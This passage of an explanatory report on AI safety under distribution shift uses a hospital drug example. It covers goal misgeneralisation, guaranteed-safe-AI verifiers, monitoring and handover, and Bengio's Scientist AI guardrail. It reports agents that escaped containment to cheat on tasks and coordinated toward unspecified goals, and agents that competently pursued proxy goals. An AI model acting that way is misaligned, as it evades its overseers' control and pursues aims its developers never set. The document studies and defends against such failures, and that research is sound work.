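| Duties that depend on harm or blame | Which actions satisfy the duty | A structural causal model, or bounds on the counterfactual | See whether the same action is acceptable across the whole range |

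Conditions count as unchanged only if the policy was already making the decisions when developers measured its results. The program that learned from records that omitted severity served the same patients in the same hospital, but it failed because it replaced the doctors whose choices had shaped those records.

A trial of the policy avoids this problem but can miss rare events, which the policy may not have learned about either. If none of 300 treated patients has an allergic reaction, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

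Deploying a policy can also change the conditions it operates in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that estimate may stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

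For a known shift, a causal model gives developers a prediction they can test. If the second hospital differs only in its mix of patients, 58% should recover when everyone receives the drug. If a small trial there finds a rate far from 58%, something else differs too.

No trial can fully check a duty that depends on counterfactual harm. The drug might harm anywhere from none to 30% of severe patients, so a hospital that forbids treatments harming more than 10% can't tell whether this one complies. It would have to find a test that identifies the patients the drug would harm, assume an answer, or restate the duty in terms of average results.

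### Planning when the shift is uncertain

A policy may also face a shift that nobody has announced. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the shift as a hidden fact that the agent must infer. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with a causal graph over its state variables. A shift changes each value of a variable into other values with fixed probabilities, like the mixtures of local interventions in the theorems about robust agents. For example, turning 60% of mild cases severe changes the first hospital's mix into the second's without changing the drug's effect on each grade of patient.

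The agent updates its joint estimate of the state and the shift as it acts. Suppose the program that doesn't observe severity assigns probability b to being in the second hospital. Its expected gain from treating the next patient is 0.15 + 0.03b, so it should treat when b is above one-third.

If b starts at 0.1, the program withholds the drug and records whether each patient recovers. Untreated patients fail to recover 45% of the time in the first hospital and 60% in the second. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of being in the second hospital by 0.60/0.45, or 1.33, and each recovery multiplies them by 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. If the program is in the second hospital, it starts treating after an average of 33 to 40 patients, and the delay results in less than one lost recovery in total.

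For one patient, the value of the best choice is the larger of 0 and 0.03b − 0.01. Plotted against b, this value is flat until b reaches one-third, then rises in a straight line. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value over any finite number of steps keeps this general shape, called piecewise linear and convex. Standard POMDP planners depend on this shape because they store the value as linear pieces. Some other kinds of uncertainty about an environment do not preserve it. The number of pieces can still grow very quickly with the number of steps. The paper has no experiments.

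The data may not be enough to identify which shift occurred. Turning every mild case severe and 40% of severe cases mild would also produce the second hospital's mix. The program can make the right decision without this information, because the right decision depends only on the resulting mix.

The problem is more serious if the true shift is missing from the agent's list. Suppose the program is treating everyone in the first hospital when the drug stops working and recovery falls from 70% to 55%. If the program considers only changes in the mix, it will infer that it is in the second hospital, where it predicts that 58% of treated patients will recover, and it will keep giving everyone a useless drug.

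### Safeguards that need less knowledge

Developers can also limit the damage from changes they can't predict by monitoring the policy's results. If the first hospital's mix changed to the second's, recovery under a program that withholds the drug would fall from 55% to 40%. With 100 patients, that drop is about three standard errors, enough to raise an alarm. But monitoring wouldn't detect an improvement in the drug, because nobody receives it. Retraining on the program's own records wouldn't reveal the improvement either, unless the hospital kept giving the drug to a few randomly chosen patients.

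When an alarm sounds, the program can abstain and hand its decisions to someone else. In the cost table, the doctors' usual practice does better than either blanket rule in both hospitals because doctors can see severity. Abstaining helps less if the fallback has no more information than the program, and it can be dangerous if the fallback is to do nothing.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a systematic version of this handover used in engineering, the *black-box simplex* architecture, in which an advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. Developers then have to verify only a few steps ahead, but they still need a model that correctly predicts which situations the backup can recover from.

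Conservative limits are useful when developers know the range a probability falls in but not its exact value. If between 40% and 90% of patients are severe, the average gain from treatment is between 0.14 and 0.19. Compared with the better blanket rule, treating everyone loses at most 0.02 per patient, while treating nobody can lose up to 0.03. A hospital that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should therefore treat everyone.

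### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can predict every effect of its actions correctly and still be unsafe if it uses those predictions to pursue the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) defined and demonstrated the problem. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

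During training, the agent always reached the coin and the end of the level together, so the rewards could not show which one mattered. A perfect transition model wouldn't settle this, because it predicts where the agent will go, not which place is worth reaching. Training with the coin in different places reduced the problem.

In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed that the problem can arise even when the designers specify the reward correctly. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties.

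A more accurate model, causal or not, can make a policy less safe if the policy has the wrong goal. Suppose a program that manages hospital care has learned to aim for short stays, which in training happened only when patients recovered. It is then deployed at a hospital that can transfer patients to a nursing home. If its model doesn't include the fact that transfers shorten stays, the program will keep treating patients, but with an accurate model it will transfer them all. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues more generally that if the reward model behind a policy's plans is biased, improving the transition model can lead the policy to plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

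*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that the training objective also matters. Most training maximises average reward, so it puts little weight on rare situations where the intended goal and the proxy differ. If they differ in one level out of 1,000, an agent that fails that level completely loses only 0.1% of the average reward. But its regret on that level is as large as it can be, so training that minimises the largest expected regret would have to correct that failure.

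The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward allows goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret does not. In simulated grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised levels, although they didn't always find a policy that met the regret criterion. Designers also have to include levels where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different behaviour, which is difficult if they haven't thought of the proxy.

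Agents have since pursued unintended goals outside such experiments. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These may not all be cases of goal misgeneralisation, because a badly designed reward can also teach the wrong goal directly.

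### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base safety on a world model that is separate from the policy. Bellot and colleagues see their limits on predicting agents from behaviour as support for work on designing and inferring world models. In the *guaranteed safe AI* approach set out by Dalrymple and colleagues, developers supply three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world
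- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can remain a black box because the verifier only needs to check its outputs. For example, the hospital might require that at least half of its patients recover as long as the share of severe cases, q, is between 40% and 90%. If the AI treats only severe patients, the recovery rate is 0.8 − 0.3q, which is at least 53% in that range, so the verifier would accept this rule. It would reject a rule of treating nobody, because recovery could fall to 35%.

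The world model has to answer interventional questions, because it predicts what will happen as a result of the AI's output. If the specification defines harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened to the same person, the model generally has to answer counterfactual questions too. A verifier that relies on a merely predictive model could produce a valid proof of a false conclusion. For example, a verifier using the records without severity could prove that 75% of patients would recover if nobody got the drug, when only 55% would.

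Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator ranks low. A learned system that generates causal models ranks higher, and developers could test it by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models that scientists have already built. Causal models that experts could fully audit rank higher still. The most ambitious world models would come with proofs that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.

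They also give a simple calculation of how model errors weaken a guarantee. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy meets the specification for n real steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over 1,000. Developers can therefore make a stronger promise if they approve the policy for a short period and recheck it before each renewal. They still need evidence for ε, and past accuracy is weak evidence if conditions change.

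Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the situations that matter most. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that developers using this approach would still have to show that the world model matches reality. He criticises a proposal to prove that DNA synthesis machines make only DNA that is safe for humans, because biologists don't know enough to define which DNA is safe. Proving only that a machine won't make known pathogens would avoid this difficulty, but the machine might still make other dangerous sequences. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson adds that even complete scientific laws would not be enough without accurate data on initial conditions.

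*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being precise. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be all a proof needs. But a sound model can also be too vague to be useful. Without data on severity, the hospital's records place the drug's effect between −0.605 and +0.395. That range is correct but too wide to show whether the drug is worth its cost.

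In a comment on the same post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He supports monitoring deployed systems but says monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal when the model is wrong. Another commenter asks how anyone could soundly model human psychology, which a capable AI might exploit, and the post offers no such model.

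The main attempt to build the necessary tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its leaders changed their plans because AI advanced faster than they expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that they stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme needed.

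In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that work to mathematical tools. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" is less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. An earlier US programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

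This approach suits software because a program's rules are written down and developers can run the program as often as they like. Neither is true of medicine or human behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes another approach, a *Scientist AI* that would predict and explain without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) develops a formal safety argument for the Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

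The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it has to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Its training must never reward it for the real-world consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance* and argue that it removes the main pressure to manipulate people.

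The ideal Predictor averages over structural causal models, weighting each by how plausible it is and how well it explains the data. The average reflects uncertainty about the causal structure but doesn't resolve it. In the earlier example of X and Y, a Predictor that gives equal weight to the two causal directions would assign a probability of 0.7 to Y = 1 after do(X = 1), while the true value is either 0.9 or 0.5, depending on which direction is correct.

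The guardrail makes an interventional comparison. It withholds an answer if

logit P(H|do(release)) − logit P(H|do(withhold)) ≥ α,

where H is a harmful event that the designers specify, logit p means log(p/(1 − p)), and α is a safety threshold. Suppose the hospital applied the same test to a recommendation to treat everyone, with H meaning that a patient does not recover. According to the records without severity, the drug multiplies the odds of H by 2.6, so a guardrail that relied on them could block the recommendation. The correct interventional probabilities show that the drug roughly halves the odds.

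This comparison doesn't measure counterfactual harm. For severe patients, the drug lowers the risk of non-recovery from 70% to 50%, so it passes even if it harms 30% of them. The model behind the Predictor could represent such harm, but the guardrail doesn't use that information.

Predictions can also influence the events they describe. Suppose doctors give a severely ill patient the drug only if the Predictor outputs a chance of recovery of 0.4 or higher. If it outputs 0.5, they treat the patient, whose chance of recovery is then 0.5. If it outputs 0.3, they don't, and the chance is 0.3. Either prediction would be accurate once the doctors acted on it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such predictions to separate software with explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the prediction that leads to less harm.

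Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of H too much even with the guardrail in place. They group possible Predictors by training loss. The probability is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training doesn't reward consequences. They haven't measured either number.

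The theorem doesn't cover misuse, harm from honest mistakes or agents built on the Predictor. It also defines danger by the ideal Predictor's beliefs instead of the real world. If the data are confounded and the starting assumptions favour the wrong explanation, the ideal Predictor could recommend withholding a useful drug, and this would not count as a failure under the theorem. The analysis also assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice. In the hospital, if no answer meant no drug, severe patients would recover 30% of the time instead of 50%.

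To validate a Scientist AI, developers would have to test its predictions, check its answers about interventions against experiments, confirm that it separates claims from facts, and show that no consequence influenced its training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this last property is difficult to establish from the system's behaviour. They specify what the software that labels claims and facts must do, but haven't completed an algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that their paper proposes experiments to test the assumptions. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

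The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports criticisms that the approach may prove less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly. Users also want AI that acts for them, which a pure predictor can't do. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that similar mathematics could provide guarantees for an agent built on the Predictor. Such an agent would have to choose actions based on their consequences, so it would need a safety argument beyond the one for the Predictor.
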